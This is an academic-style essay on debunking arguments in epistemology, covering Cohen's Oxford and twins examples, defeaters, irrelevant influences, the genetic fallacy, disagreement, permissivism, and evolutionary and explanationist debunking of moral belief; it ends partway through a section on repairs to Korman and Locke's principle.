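# Debunking arguments from the causal origins of belief

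## The challenge "you only believe that because"

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because of what explains why someone holds it. In everyday talk it is usually an accusation: you only believe that because you are a Christian, or an American, or because your parents did. Philosophers have made more elaborate arguments of this kind against beliefs about morality, mathematics, colour, religion and the flow of time. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds a common structure in all of them and notes several rival names (genealogical arguments, etiological arguments, reliability challenges). Such arguments have a poor reputation, which they partly deserve. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, complains of decades of misuse in parts of the humanities and social sciences, where writers made a surprising guess about the source of a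 view, then treated the guess as established and the view as discredited. Still, some explanations of a belief plainly do undermine it, and it is hard to say which ones and why.

### Oxford, Harvard and the twins

G. A. Cohen's *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000) gives an example that later writers often discuss. In 1961 Cohen, a student at McGill, could do graduate work in philosophy at Harvard or Oxford. One of his teachers told him that Harvard's W. V. O. Quine outclassed Oxford's A. J. Ayer. Cohen had no opinion on that and chose Oxford because moving to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether a claim was analytic, meaning true only because of what its words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), or synthetic, meaning true for some more substantial reason ("all bachelors are tetchy", if they are). In his second year he read the article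 in which Quine denied that truths divide up in this way. He did not want Quine to be right, but he also did not want that wish to settle the matter, so he worked hard at the arguments and decided that they failed.

Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Oxford accepted it. Both groups had access to the same arguments, as Vavova (2016) stresses in *Irrelevant Influences*. Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. He supposed that students in each place found the local arguments more persuasive because of the teachers who presented them and the students' ties to those teachers. So in some sense of "because", he believed in the distinction because he had studied at Oxford. He found this "disturbing", since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the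 distinction sound.

Cohen's example is weak evidence about philosophers in general. He gives no count of who believed what, and some students may have chosen a department because its philosophy already appealed to them. That second doubt doesn't apply to Cohen himself, who knew little about Oxford philosophy before he arrived. The example also shows that people can't avoid the challenge by setting aside religion and politics and sticking to technical matters, because the analytic/synthetic distinction is about as technical as philosophy gets.

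Cohen's other example is imaginary. Identical twins are separated at birth, and one grows up a devout Presbyterian, the other a devout Roman Catholic. Twenty years later they meet and argue, but neither changes their mind, because each has heard the other's arguments before and knows the replies. Then each realizes that if they had been raised in the other's home, they would almost certainly belong to the other's church. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both of them to carry on believing as before. The meeting doesn't challenge the Christianity they share, but meeting a Jewish triplet would, and meeting an atheist quadruplet would challenge their belief in God. It might also challenge the quadruplet's atheism.

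A plausible story about a hypothetical twin should be just as troubling as a real twin, and Cohen tells such a story about himself. He grew up in a communist family and became an uncompromising egalitarian. A twin raised in a politically moderate home, who accepted a limited amount of inequality, would disturb his confidence even without a new argument. John Stuart Mill had observed much the same thing in 1859, when he said that the causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Boot quotes this passage in a reply to Cohen, also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*.

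### Reasons and causes

A person's reasons for a belief are the considerations she takes to show that it is true. The causes of her belief may include those reasons, but they also include many other things, such as her school, her friends, her mood that day and the fact that she was born. The challenge "you only believe that because" relies on the ambiguity of "because", which can introduce either a reason or a cause.

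Cohen claims that upbringing explains the difference between the twins, namely why one believes the Presbyterian doctrine rather than the Catholic one and her sister the reverse. He does not claim that they hold their beliefs for no reason, or that they never examined them. Each may believe what the two churches have in common entirely because she drew the right conclusion from good evidence. Even the influence of upbringing on where they differ would be harmless if one of them could point to better grounds for her own side. A person who grew up learning that the earth is round can admit without worry that flat-earther parents would have made him a flat-earther, because he can reasonably say that his grounds are overwhelming. Cohen thinks neither twin can honestly claim such an advantage over her sister.

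Cohen turned the worry into an explicit argument. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it. You lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think your grounds are better than the other side's. Many people with inherited beliefs can readily come to see that they differ from their rivals only in upbringing, not in the quality of their grounds, so those beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound; he found the premises hard to fault and the conclusion hard to accept. He rejected the reply that Oxford may have offered a deeper case for the distinction than outsiders ever heard, because Harvard presumably offered a correspondingly deeper case against it.

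Boot objects that the third step wrongly treats reasons and causes as competing explanations, and confuses what first produced a belief with what sustains it now. In his view, Cohen's training may have given him the belief, but he kept it because he had studied Quine's arguments, and that study might have changed his mind, as reading Hume changed Kant's. This is a fair description of how Cohen saw himself. But it is a weaker defence of his belief than it seems, because the Harvard graduates had also read and thought about the arguments, and most people in both places still agreed with their teachers. Boot is right, though, that a belief can come to rest on something other than what first produced it, and any debunking argument has to allow for that.

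### The form of a debunking argument

Kahane gives the argument two premises:

- Causal premise: X explains the person's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

A process is "off track" if it does not track the truth. The simplest case is deciding what to believe by flipping a coin. Most real off-track processes are less random, and familiar examples are self-interest and vanity.

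One of Kahane's examples is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. To add some detail, suppose the son gives up a steady job to open a bar, and she is certain that his choice is admirable. The causal premise is that her affection explains her certainty. The epistemic premise is that if he had kept the job, her affection would have made her equally certain that keeping it was admirable, so her affection is no guide to which choice deserves admiration. It follows that her belief is unjustified, though the choice may still have been admirable.

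The full causal explanation of any belief includes something off track. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this doesn't undermine his belief. For the causal premise to hold, Kahane therefore requires that the off-track process leave no room for anything that does track the truth. Suppose the mother had also questioned her son closely about his reasons and changed her mind twice. What she learned might then explain her verdict, even if she questioned him out of affection.

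He applies the same test to the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease prompted Marx's thinking, it might only have led him to look for good reasons, which he then found and which sustained his belief. The debunker has to show that this did not happen, perhaps by showing that the same motive also shaped Marx's search for reasons and his judgment of what he found, but casual debunkers rarely try to do this.

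A debunker can also argue without identifying a belief's real cause in any detail. Korman imagines someone who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that the author wrote it as fiction, with no information about any distant planet. This discovery undermines the reader's beliefs by showing that nothing connects them to the planet, and it hardly matters what inspired the author. The much-discussed argument that evolution shaped moral beliefs for their usefulness in reproduction, whether or not they were true, relies on the same sort of missing connection.

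### What kind of damage a debunking argument does

In epistemology, a defeater is information that takes away the support for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* summarizes the work of the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished two kinds. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the painter tells you he used white paint, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the belief false. If he instead tells you red lamps are shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that the wall's appearance gave your belief, but it isn't evidence that the wall is another colour, because red walls also look red under red lamps.

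Debunking arguments supply undercutting defeaters. Kahane calls them purely negative because they can show that someone is unjustified in believing p, but cannot on their own show that p is false or that anyone is justified in denying it. They can undermine the justification of both sides in a dispute, as they would if Oxford and Harvard had trained their students to hold opposing views.

A related idea is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence on a question, rather than evidence about the question itself. *Higher Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) gives the examples of learning that you are tired, that someone has drugged you, or that other competent and well-informed people disagree with you. A nurse might work out a dose from a patient's chart and then remember that she has been awake for thirty hours. The chart is as accurate as before,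 and its figures still yield her answer if she did the sum correctly, but she now has less reason to trust that she did. Under the red lamps, by contrast, the wall's appearance no longer supports the observer's belief, even if the observer is perfectly alert.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that epistemologists have no agreed definition of the term, but that some count facts about a religious upbringing as an example. Cohen's discovery seems to be another example. Where he studied doesn't make Quine's arguments better or worse, but if it matters at all, it affects how far he should trust his own judgment of them.

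### Irrelevant does not mean harmful

The standard term for the causes that worry Cohen is Vavova's "irrelevant influence", a factor that has influenced someone's belief that p and does not bear on whether p is true. Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on the person and the belief, so no type of cause, whether social, genetic or historical, is always irrelevant. Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her opinions about gay rights without bearing on whether they are true, but it is relevant to Vavova's belief about where Elise was born. An irrelevant influence can also lead someone away from their family's views. For example, having very devout parents sometimes leads a person to become a staunch atheist.

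Calling an influence on a belief "irrelevant" in this sense does not imply that the belief is faulty. In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, Schechter describes getting hungry, looking in his fridge and seeing that the bulb had burned out. His hunger helped to cause his belief about the bulb but had no bearing on the state of the bulb, so it meets both halves of the definition. Nothing is wrong with the belief, since he saw the bulb for himself. He also holds many beliefs about Providence, Rhode Island, only because an interest in philosophy led to a job there. Vavova deliberately keeps the definition neutral, because defining "irrelevant" as "damaging" would settle by fiat the dispute over whether such influences ever require anyone to change their mind.

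### Losing a justification and never having had one

Someone who challenges a belief by pointing to its cause may be making either of two charges, which the philosopher Roger White distinguishes. A cause is an undermining debunker if discovering it takes away a justification the believer had until then. It is a blocking debunker if it kept her from having a justification in the first place, whether or not she finds out about it.

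If a man believes that his investments are safe only because he cannot bear to think otherwise, his belief rests on wishful thinking and was never justified, even if he had sound financial statements that could have justified it. When he discovers his motive, he learns that his belief was unjustified all along. A woman might instead form the same belief by reading her statements properly, then hear from a normally reliable friend that a hypnotist planted it. Her belief was justified until then, but now she has reason to doubt it, even if her friend is mistaken. Schechter makes the general point that misleading information debunks as effectively as accurate information, because the damage depends on what a person has reason to think about the belief's origin, whether or not it is true. Some theories of justification would not fault the man while he is unaware of his motive, but Kahane argues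 that on any plausible theory he may not keep the belief once he knows.

A remark about someone's background can also simply prompt him to recheck a belief. Suppose a friend tells a father that he only thinks the local school is good because he went there himself. The father looks up the latest inspection report, finds it dismal and changes his mind. His reason is the report, which would have been just as good a reason if he had come across it by chance. Schechter sets such effects aside as "merely psychological", since news about origins may draw attention to how little evidence a person has, or to alternatives she had neglected, without itself counting as evidence. This is easy to confuse with debunking because in both cases somebody hears an explanation of her belief and becomes less sure of it. One way to tell them apart is to ask what should happen if the recheck supports the belief.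 If the remark was only a prompt, a good report should restore the father's confidence completely. If it gave him grounds to distrust his own judgment of schools, he also has grounds to distrust his favourable reading of the report.

### The puzzle

For Vavova, the problem is that irrelevant influences on belief must matter sometimes but not always. They affect practically everything anyone believes, so if they always made a belief irrational, hardly any belief would be rational. But someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, just as she should if she opened even an out-of-date atlas that gave Augusta. An account of debunking has to count the hypnotized belief as debunked but not the one about the fridge bulb, and it should also address Cohen's case, which falls somewhere between them.

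Philosophers disagree first about whether a belief's origin ever matters once the reasons for the belief have been considered. Those who think it can matter disagree about what a bad origin lacks: an explanatory link between the belief and the facts, a tendency for the belief to have been different if the facts had been, or simply decent odds of being right. They also disagree about whether the person challenged may use the contested belief in her own defence. Cohen could reply that the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound and that he was therefore lucky to have gone to Oxford, but it is not obvious whether this answers the challenge or evades it. White suspects that the worry is really about disagreement and that the causal story adds nothing. Vavova denies this. Another problem is that a test strict enough to discredit the twins' beliefs may also discredit memory, science and the debunker's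 own premises. In any actual dispute, someone also has to show that the alleged cause produced the belief.

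## Why some hold that origins are irrelevant

The simplest case for ignoring a belief's origin is a dilemma, which Vavova sets out on behalf of a view she rejects. Either G. A. Cohen has good reasons for accepting the analytic/synthetic distinction or he doesn't. If he doesn't, he should give it up, wherever he studied. If he does, noticing the pattern among Oxford and Harvard graduates doesn't make those reasons any worse. Either way, the fact that he studied at Oxford seems irrelevant. Philosophers have defended this conclusion, or something close to it, on different grounds, some better than others.

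### The genetic fallacy

Many people learn in a first logic course that it is a mistake to judge a claim by where it came from. The psychologist Justin Barrett, in his foreword to Clark's *God and the Brain* (2019), says that logicians have traditionally counted it a fallacy to treat the causes of a belief as invalidating it. His example is telling someone that they only think the Beatles are greater than Drake because they are old. The usual name for the mistake is the genetic fallacy ("genetic" here means "to do with origins"). The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry, in the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, credits the name to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, whose logic textbook appeared in 1934. (Morris Cohen is not the Cohen who went to Oxford.)

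People who make the charge often rely on a distinction that Hans Reichenbach drew in the same decade between the context of discovery, or how someone came upon an idea, and the context of justification, or what supports it. The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who dreamed of a snake eating its own tail and came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring. In *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, McBrayer (2018) writes that Kekulé later confirmed the idea by experiment, and that it would be silly to object to his results because the idea came from a dream.

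Boudry gives a less innocent example, the Nazi campaign against smoking. Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, German scientists were among the first to connect smoking with cancer, and Hitler gave his own money to an institute for research on the dangers of tobacco. When other countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry used this history to argue against them. That argument is fallacious, because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming and researchers would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. Likewise, if a man can prove that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter whether he learned it while drunk, from a Nazi teacher, with money riding on the answer.

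A claim's origin does matter when the claim has no other support. At a Ouija séance people rest their hands on a cup, which moves around a circle of letters and spells out words. They don't feel themselves pushing it, so they conclude that a spirit is. Psychologists explain the movement by the ideomotor response, tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. The cup's movement was the participants' only evidence for the spirit, so once they know what caused it, they have none left. It is still logically possible that a spirit was present, but that is a very weak defence of the belief.

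McBrayer compares a source of beliefs to an urn of marbles. If you draw a marble without looking and then learn that 90% of the marbles in the urn are white, you have good reason to think yours is white. In the same way, learning that 90% of the beliefs from a source are true, or that most are false, gives you evidence about the next one. He and Boudry both conclude that the genetic fallacy does not exist. They are right if the supposed fallacy is drawing any conclusion at all from a belief's origin, but people do sometimes make the mistake that the tobacco industry encouraged. Boudry also seems too strict when he says that only rock-solid independent support makes a belief's history irrelevant. A doctor with one decent trial in favour of a treatment has some support for it, whatever first got her interested. If she then learns that the colleague who recommended it was being paid, she should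 stop counting his recommendation as evidence but still count the trial.

A more systematic way to decide when origins matter is to ask whether the cause of a belief is also the evidence for it. McBrayer gives the example of a driver who thinks her tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If she learns that someone has cut the wire to the gauge, she has an undercutting defeater and should suspend judgment. If she learns that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" whenever the tank is empty, she also has a rebutting defeater, because the reading is now a reason to think the tank is empty. This is an exception to Kahane's description of debunking as purely negative, though few real sources of belief are so reliably wrong. Kekulé's dream, by contrast, was never part of the evidence for his theory, so learning about it can't take evidence away. McBrayer goes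 further, arguing that if a cause is not part of the evidence and does not correlate with either truth or falsehood, learning about it should not affect the belief.

That last step would mean that attending Oxford gave G. A. Cohen no reason to doubt the analytic/synthetic distinction, since it was no part of his case for the distinction. But it would also mean that tiredness gives the sleepless nurse no reason to doubt her sum, since it isn't part of her evidence, when in fact it does. McBrayer could perhaps reply that her sense of having done the sum correctly is itself evidence, and that tiredness makes it unreliable. Cohen's sense that Quine's arguments fail would then be evidence too, and Oxford might have made that unreliable. The distinction between discovery and justification protects people whose reasons anyone can check without relying on their judgment, but Cohen's reasons can't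 be checked that way.

### Counting it as luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a bolder defence. In Dworkin (1996), *Objectivity and Truth*, he argued against attempts to show from outside morality, using only facts about psychology or about what exists, that no moral claim is objectively true. To give his opponents their best chance, he imagined that psychology had proved that self-interest, conscious or unconscious, drives everyone's moral opinions. He called this the "bleak thesis" and knew of no reason to believe it.

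Dworkin imagines a woman with a large income who thinks that justice requires higher taxes to help the poor, and who is rather proud of this opinion because she would have to pay them. She then learns that a hidden selfish motive produced it. Dworkin asks what reason she now has to change her mind, since her opinion was about justice, not about her own psychology, and she never offered her unselfishness as an argument for the taxes. She can count it as "a piece of luck" that justice and her interests coincide. She would have thought otherwise if her interests had been different, but Dworkin adds that she already knew she would have had different views if she had been born into a very different culture. Vavova gives the same reply about upbringing in general, saying that if your upbringing inclined you towards what the evidence supports, you were fortunate. Dworkin compares the woman to theologians,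 from Augustine to Calvin, who held that people saw the truth only because God had chosen them. These theologians still thought they were among the chosen, although they knew that others could think so wrongly.

The example rests on the general claim that psychological facts cannot establish what justice requires without a moral premise to connect the two. A follower of Kant, who thinks that only acts done from reason have moral worth, might find the bleak thesis devastating. Someone who thinks that morality is about increasing human happiness could accept it and still favour the taxes, because the thesis gives no reason to doubt that happiness is good or that the taxes would produce it.

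This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from the bleak thesis that nothing is just or unjust. But a debunking argument has the more modest conclusion that the woman's belief is unjustified, and it needs only the premise that hidden self-interest is a poor guide to justice. She probably accepts that premise already when she thinks about other people. Dworkin has shown that the news is not a rebutting defeater, which leaves open whether it is an undercutting one. He also says that she has to think either that she ought to vote for the taxes or that she has no such obligation. Later in the same essay, however, he allows that someone who finds neither side's arguments stronger may be uncertain and needs no further reason for it. So the woman doesn't have to be confident of either view, even though she has to vote or stay at home.

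Vavova objects that such a view would let a person ignore even the most damning news about how she formed a belief, as long as the news was about her and not the subject of the belief. The woman who was hypnotized into her belief about Portland could disregard the hypnotist but not the old atlas, which seems absurd. Vavova also imagines a layperson who believes that the dinosaur Barosaurus was small and lithe, then hears that the world's experts think it was big and heavy. The layperson should revise this belief even if the experts happen to be wrong. Paleontologists' opinions don't affect how large the animal was, but they are excellent evidence that someone who disagrees has made a mistake.

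Dworkin can answer these particular cases. He accepts causal tests for beliefs about the physical world, because physical things can act on the nervous system, and for astrology and orthodox religion, because both offer causal explanations. He exempts moral, aesthetic, mathematical and philosophical beliefs, which include Cohen's belief about the analytic/synthetic distinction. But the hypnotist example can be changed to involve a moral belief. Suppose the hypnotist makes a man believe that eating meat is wrong, and makes the usual arguments for that conclusion seem compelling to him. It is hard to see why the man should worry less than the woman with the belief about Portland. According to Vavova, Dworkin later accepted, in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), the consequences she calls absurd, which is consistent with his position but a lot to accept.

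It is also hard to reconcile with Dworkin's claim in the 1996 essay that people can have more confidence in a moral opinion if they can explain how those who disagree came to be mistaken. He suggests, for example, that economic pressure may have blinded slave owners to the wrongness of slavery. If learning of a distorting influence on those who disagree can raise my confidence, learning of a similar influence on me should be able to lower it.

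### Is it only disagreement?

In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), which Vavova discusses, Roger White agrees that Cohen has something to worry about but doubts that it is the origin of his belief. In White's view, facts about origins have sceptical force only by "piggybacking" on other things that already have it, such as disagreement. Able philosophers at Harvard rejected what Cohen accepted, and that disagreement might have shaken him even if he had never thought about graduate schools.

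We can test this by keeping the amount of disagreement fixed and varying the correlation. Suppose half of all philosophers accept the distinction. In one version, nearly all who accept it trained at Oxford and nearly all who reject it trained at Harvard. In the other, each school produces both sorts in equal numbers. Cohen faces the same number of capable opponents in both versions, so if origins add nothing, he should be about equally worried. But in the first version he also learns that students at one or both schools were probably following their teachers. His Oxford friends' agreement should then reassure him less, since they might well have agreed with him whether or not the arguments were good. By the same reasoning, the number of dissenters from Harvard should impress him less. So the correlation does seem to matter, although it doesn't always make things worse for him.

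White himself considers the opposite change, in which the disagreement is removed and the influence stays. Suppose that Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to believe that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White grants that this undermines Cohen's belief, and he suggests two possible explanations. Cohen may know that professors can sway their students in less than rational ways. Or he may know that clever philosophers can make a strong case even for a false view, so that any students at Harvard would end up agreeing with their professors. White thinks that if these are the best explanations, the worry is still about disagreement.

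Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, develops the idea as the Disagreement Hypothesis. "Contingency anxiety" is his term for the unease people feel on discovering that a belief depends on some arbitrary feature of their background. He claims that if these cases involve defeaters at all, they do so because disagreement is epistemically significant. He acknowledges that some of the cases seem to contain no disagreement, and that the hypothesis seems to make the discovery about one's background irrelevant to whether one should revise the belief, but he argues that a defender can overcome both obstacles.

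On the first, he suggests that some disagreement is only "arbitrarily absent". Suppose that a second doctor would have rejected a colleague's diagnosis but caught flu on the day of the appointment. Her illness is no reason to trust the diagnosis, and if the first doctor learns what she would have said, he should take it almost as seriously as if she had said it. The missing Harvard students are like the doctor with flu. Vavova agrees that absences of this kind can be evidence of error. The defender needs some such restriction because, for any belief, we can imagine someone who disagrees, and if all these possible people counted, nobody could be confident of anything.

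Vavova still rejects the hypothesis. Even if every irrelevant influence came with some actual or possible disagreement, that correlation would not show that the disagreement was the source of the worry. Disagreement and irrelevant influence can also be evidence of different mistakes. When two people add up a column of figures and get different totals, the best explanation is usually a slip. When a belief follows a person's background, the fault is more likely to be systematic, such as bias or indoctrination. And some bad influences leave nobody to disagree. A dictator might brainwash the entire population. Evolution might have inclined humans towards certain beliefs because the beliefs were useful, and if it had gone differently, there might have been no creatures with opinions at all. The lack of dissent doesn't make the belief any safer in either case. She concludes that disagreement and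 irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence of error, and that either can alert people to the other.

A defender of the hypothesis could answer that people the dictator had missed would disagree, and that their absence is arbitrary. That may be so, but those people presumably matter because they escaped the brainwashing. The defender has to use the causal story to decide which imaginary dissenters count, so it is hard to accept that the story adds nothing. White's point is more persuasive for Cohen's actual situation, where many real opponents had read the same articles.

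### More than one rational answer

Permissivism is the view that the same body of evidence can sometimes rationally support different conclusions. If it is true, Cohen might seem to have nothing to regret, because his evidence allowed him to rationally accept the distinction and would have allowed him to reject it if he had gone to Harvard.

Permissivism has some intuitive appeal. Gideon Rosen, one of its defenders, points to divided juries in hard cases and to scientists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and thinks that nobody in these disputes need be irrational. Permissivists usually explain this by saying that what it is rational to believe depends on features of the thinker as well as on the evidence. These features may include the thinker's epistemic standards, which are roughly how he takes evidence into account. In Vavova's example, one person values a theory's explanatory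 power more than its simplicity, and another values simplicity more. They may accept different theories on the same evidence, and if both standards are rational, both people are rational too.

But a person can fail to live up to his own standards. Suppose that a doctoral student sincerely prefers simple theories, but finds from his notes that he brought up simplicity whenever the simpler theory was his supervisor's and forgot about it whenever it wasn't. Permissivism doesn't help him, because even if other people could rationally have reached his conclusions, he now has reason to think that he didn't. Miriam Schoenfield, herself a permissivist, reads Cohen's case this way in *Permission to Believe* (2012). According to Vavova, Schoenfield holds that people generally needn't worry about irrelevant influences where the evidence permits more than one answer. She makes an exception for Cohen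 because what he learned may give him reason to think that he reasoned in ways that conflict with his other beliefs and standards. Only an extreme permissivist, for whom any response to the evidence is rational, could rule this out, and on that view nothing could count as evidence that someone had reasoned badly.

The permissivist's defence works better for someone who got her standards from her upbringing and has followed them faithfully. If one of Cohen's twins learned at home to give great weight to church tradition, and the other to give more weight to her own reading of scripture, each may draw the right conclusion by her own standards. Neither need be irrational, but that doesn't settle whether either should be confident. Vavova points out that an irrelevant influence might be evidence that a belief is false without being evidence that the believer is irrational. Where the twins contradict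 each other, at least one of them is wrong, and a twin who knows that her standards came from her upbringing can still ask why standards acquired that way should lead her to the truth.

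## Beliefs that the facts do not explain

A twin who asks why her upbringing should have led her to the truth could look for a point in the history of that upbringing where the truth made a difference. Perhaps her grandparents joined their church because they had studied its claims and found good evidence for them. If she finds no such point, explanationists think she has a problem, because they hold that learning about a belief's origin defeats the belief when it reveals no suitable explanatory link between the belief and the facts. Much of the debate over this idea has concerned morality, where it is unusually hard to say how the facts could affect what anyone thinks.

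### Harman's burning cat

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman imagines that you turn a corner, see some children set fire to a cat and immediately judge that they are doing something wrong. To explain why you believe there is a cat in front of you, we would have to mention the cat. But ordinary facts, such as what the children did and how you feel about cruelty, seem enough to explain why you think they are doing wrong, without adding that it really was wrong. Korman explains in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics* that this threatens to make moral facts irrelevant to your reaction, in which case your reaction is no evidence about them.

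Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we can test whether the wrongness explains your condemnation, because if one thing explains another, the second usually would not have happened without the first. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, but everything else had been as similar as possible, they would probably have been racing their bikes, and you would not have condemned them. So the wrongness does seem to make a difference. Someone who thinks nothing is ever wrong will get the opposite result, because for her the nearest situation without wrongdoing is the actual one, in which you do condemn the children. But Korman thinks a moral realist may use her own moral views here, since Harman's complaint was that moral facts would explain nothing even if they were as realists suppose.

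Korman adds a condition, which he illustrates with an imaginary philosopher called Shmurgeon. Shmurgeon accepts that the wrongness of the act plays no part in explaining his judgment, but points out that he would not have condemned a bike race. Korman argues that once Shmurgeon admits he makes his moral judgments for reasons that have nothing to do with what is actually wrong, he can't use those judgments to work out what would have happened if nobody had done wrong. This is the central claim of explanationism. Its opponents deny it and think a missing explanation matters only if it shows that the belief could easily have been mistaken, or has some similar defect.

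### Joyce's pills and White's party

Richard Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) contains the best-known example of a belief that the facts do not explain, which Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. In the example, one pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe he lost. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the second pill. The discovery puts your belief on what Joyce calls "the dubious list", though it doesn't show that Napoleon won. Joyce thinks evolutionary theory does the same to moral beliefs, because it explains them by the cooperation that moral judgment made possible, with no claim or assumption that any of them is true.

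A pill of this kind produces a particular belief, while evolution, on Joyce's account, produced only the capacity to think in moral terms. Sinclair points out that this capacity doesn't by itself explain any moral judgment. Joyce responds with a "concept pill", which makes you form beliefs about Napoleon in general, while triggers in your surroundings determine at random which ones you form. Those beliefs would be dubious too, but only because the triggers are random. If the pill gave you the concept and you then read some good histories of the Napoleonic wars, your beliefs would be fine. So the debunker also has to show that whatever turns the moral capacity into particular judgments does not track the truth. Sinclair says debunkers usually just assume this.

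Roger White's example of a party reveals a related gap. Suppose, for instance, that a host admits only people who believe that whales are mammals. Her policy explains why everyone at the party believes it, but not why any particular guest does. One may have read it in a biology book. Natural selection similarly removes those who lack some trait, so it can explain why all the survivors hold a belief without explaining why any one of them holds it. A debunker could answer that people today inherited their moral dispositions from the survivors, and that the explanation of this inheritance does not involve moral facts either. That may be so, but she is then relying on an account of how individuals get their beliefs, and she has to show that argument and reflection contributed little to those beliefs.

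Sinclair also objects that an explanation may include the relevant facts under another name. Suppose Jo believes that the water in her pipes has frozen, and we explain this by saying that the H2O in the pipes has frozen. This doesn't use the word "water", but water is H2O, so the explanation doesn't undermine her belief. In the same way, if an act is wrong because it causes unwanted agony, an explanation of my judgment that cites the agony may connect the judgment to the wrongness. Joyce argues that moral facts cannot be identified with natural ones. Sinclair thinks a looser relation is enough, as long as an act's wrongness depends on its natural features and my judgment responds to those features.

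### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) has a narrower target than Joyce's book. She argues against moral realism, which she defines as the view that at least some facts about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has deeply influenced what human beings value.
2. A realist must either deny or accept that this influence was related to the independent truths about value.
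3. If she denies it, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would be a huge coincidence if they had ended up matching it, and we have no grounds for thinking that they did.
4. If she accepts it, she has to explain the relation. The obvious proposal is that grasping the truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
5. That proposal is a worse scientific explanation of our values than one that leaves the truths out.
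6. So realism leads either to scepticism about value or to bad science, and we should reject it.

Step 5 contains most of the scientific content. Street calls the realist's proposal the tracking account and its rival the adaptive link account. According to the adaptive link account, thinking that you ought to feed your children makes you more likely to feed them, and fed children tend to survive. Korman lists three advantages of this account. It does not require a realm of moral truths. It explains why creatures who have few offspring and need their neighbours' cooperation came to value what we do. And it is clearer than the tracking account, since nobody can say how the fact that feeding children really is obligatory would help anyone survive. Street thinks beliefs about fires, predators and cliffs are different, because we can't explain why it was useful to notice cliffs without assuming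 that there were cliffs to fall off.

Street thinks we should give up the idea that moral truths are independent of what we value, rather than conclude that all our moral beliefs are unjustified. If what is valuable depends on what we value, we should expect the two to match. Korman calls arguments of this type conditional, because they show only what a certain kind of theorist is committed to. A realist who identifies moral facts with natural ones can resist step 5 in the way Sinclair suggests. Many others resist step 3 by proposing a further fact that explains both our values and the moral truths.

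### The naive principle

Harman, Joyce and Street all need a rule about when a missing explanation does damage. Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, try to find one. The simplest candidate, which they call naive, is this:

- If someone is not entitled to believe that the fact that p explains her belief that p, then her belief that p is defeated.

Being "entitled" to believe something means being rationally permitted to believe it. The rule deliberately concerns what a person may reasonably think about the explanation of her belief, and not simply whether the facts explain it, because a brain in a vat can have no hands but experience everything as if it did. It seems justified in believing that it has hands, although no hands explain the belief.

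The naive principle gives the right result in a case much like the book about a distant planet. Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, and she believes it. She then learns that the author was making things up and had never been to Namibia, read about it or spoken to anyone who had been there. Nysha can no longer think that Namibian butterflies had anything to do with her belief, and she should give it up.

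But the naive principle fails for an ordinary belief. Sonny believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, and he realizes that tomorrow's sunrise cannot explain his belief because it hasn't happened yet. The principle implies that he should stop believing the sun will rise, which is absurd. A workable rule must also allow for cases where the explanation runs from mind to world. For example, Korman's dog is named Emmylou because he decided that this was her name.

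The principle is also lenient in that it lets people use a contested belief to defend that same belief. Suppose a woman who believes in a creator of all things learns that her belief is a by-product of evolution. She can reason that the creator made everything, including evolution, and so does explain her belief. Korman and Locke accept this reasoning. They argue that forbidding her to use the contested belief would assume that it is already defeated, when the principle is supposed to determine whether it is. Others will find this defense much too easy, since the evolutionary explanation gave her no new reason to believe in a creator.

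### Four repairs

The first repair requires only that some fact from the same domain as tomorrow's sunrise explain Sonny's belief. Past sunrises are facts about sunrises, and they do explain it. But every fact belongs to many domains. Sonny's belief is also about tomorrow, and no facts about tomorrow explain it, so if every domain has to supply an explanation, his belief is still defeated. If one domain is enough, Nysha's belief about butterflies is no longer defeated. The author must have picked up the name "Namibia" through a chain of speakers leading back to the country, so a fact about Namibia does help to explain her belief. Korman and Locke, who had proposed this repair a year earlier, now see no principled way to choose the right domain.

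Another repair allows the belief and the fact to share an explanation. If I click "send" and conclude that my email is in your inbox, the email's arrival doesn't explain my belief, but my click explains both. Likewise, the earlier positions and movements of the sun and the earth explain both why the sun will rise tomorrow and why Sonny expects it to. This repair accommodates many predictions. However, the Big Bang presumably helps to explain both Nysha's belief and any butterflies there are in Namibia, so the rule needs some restriction on what counts as a common explanation.

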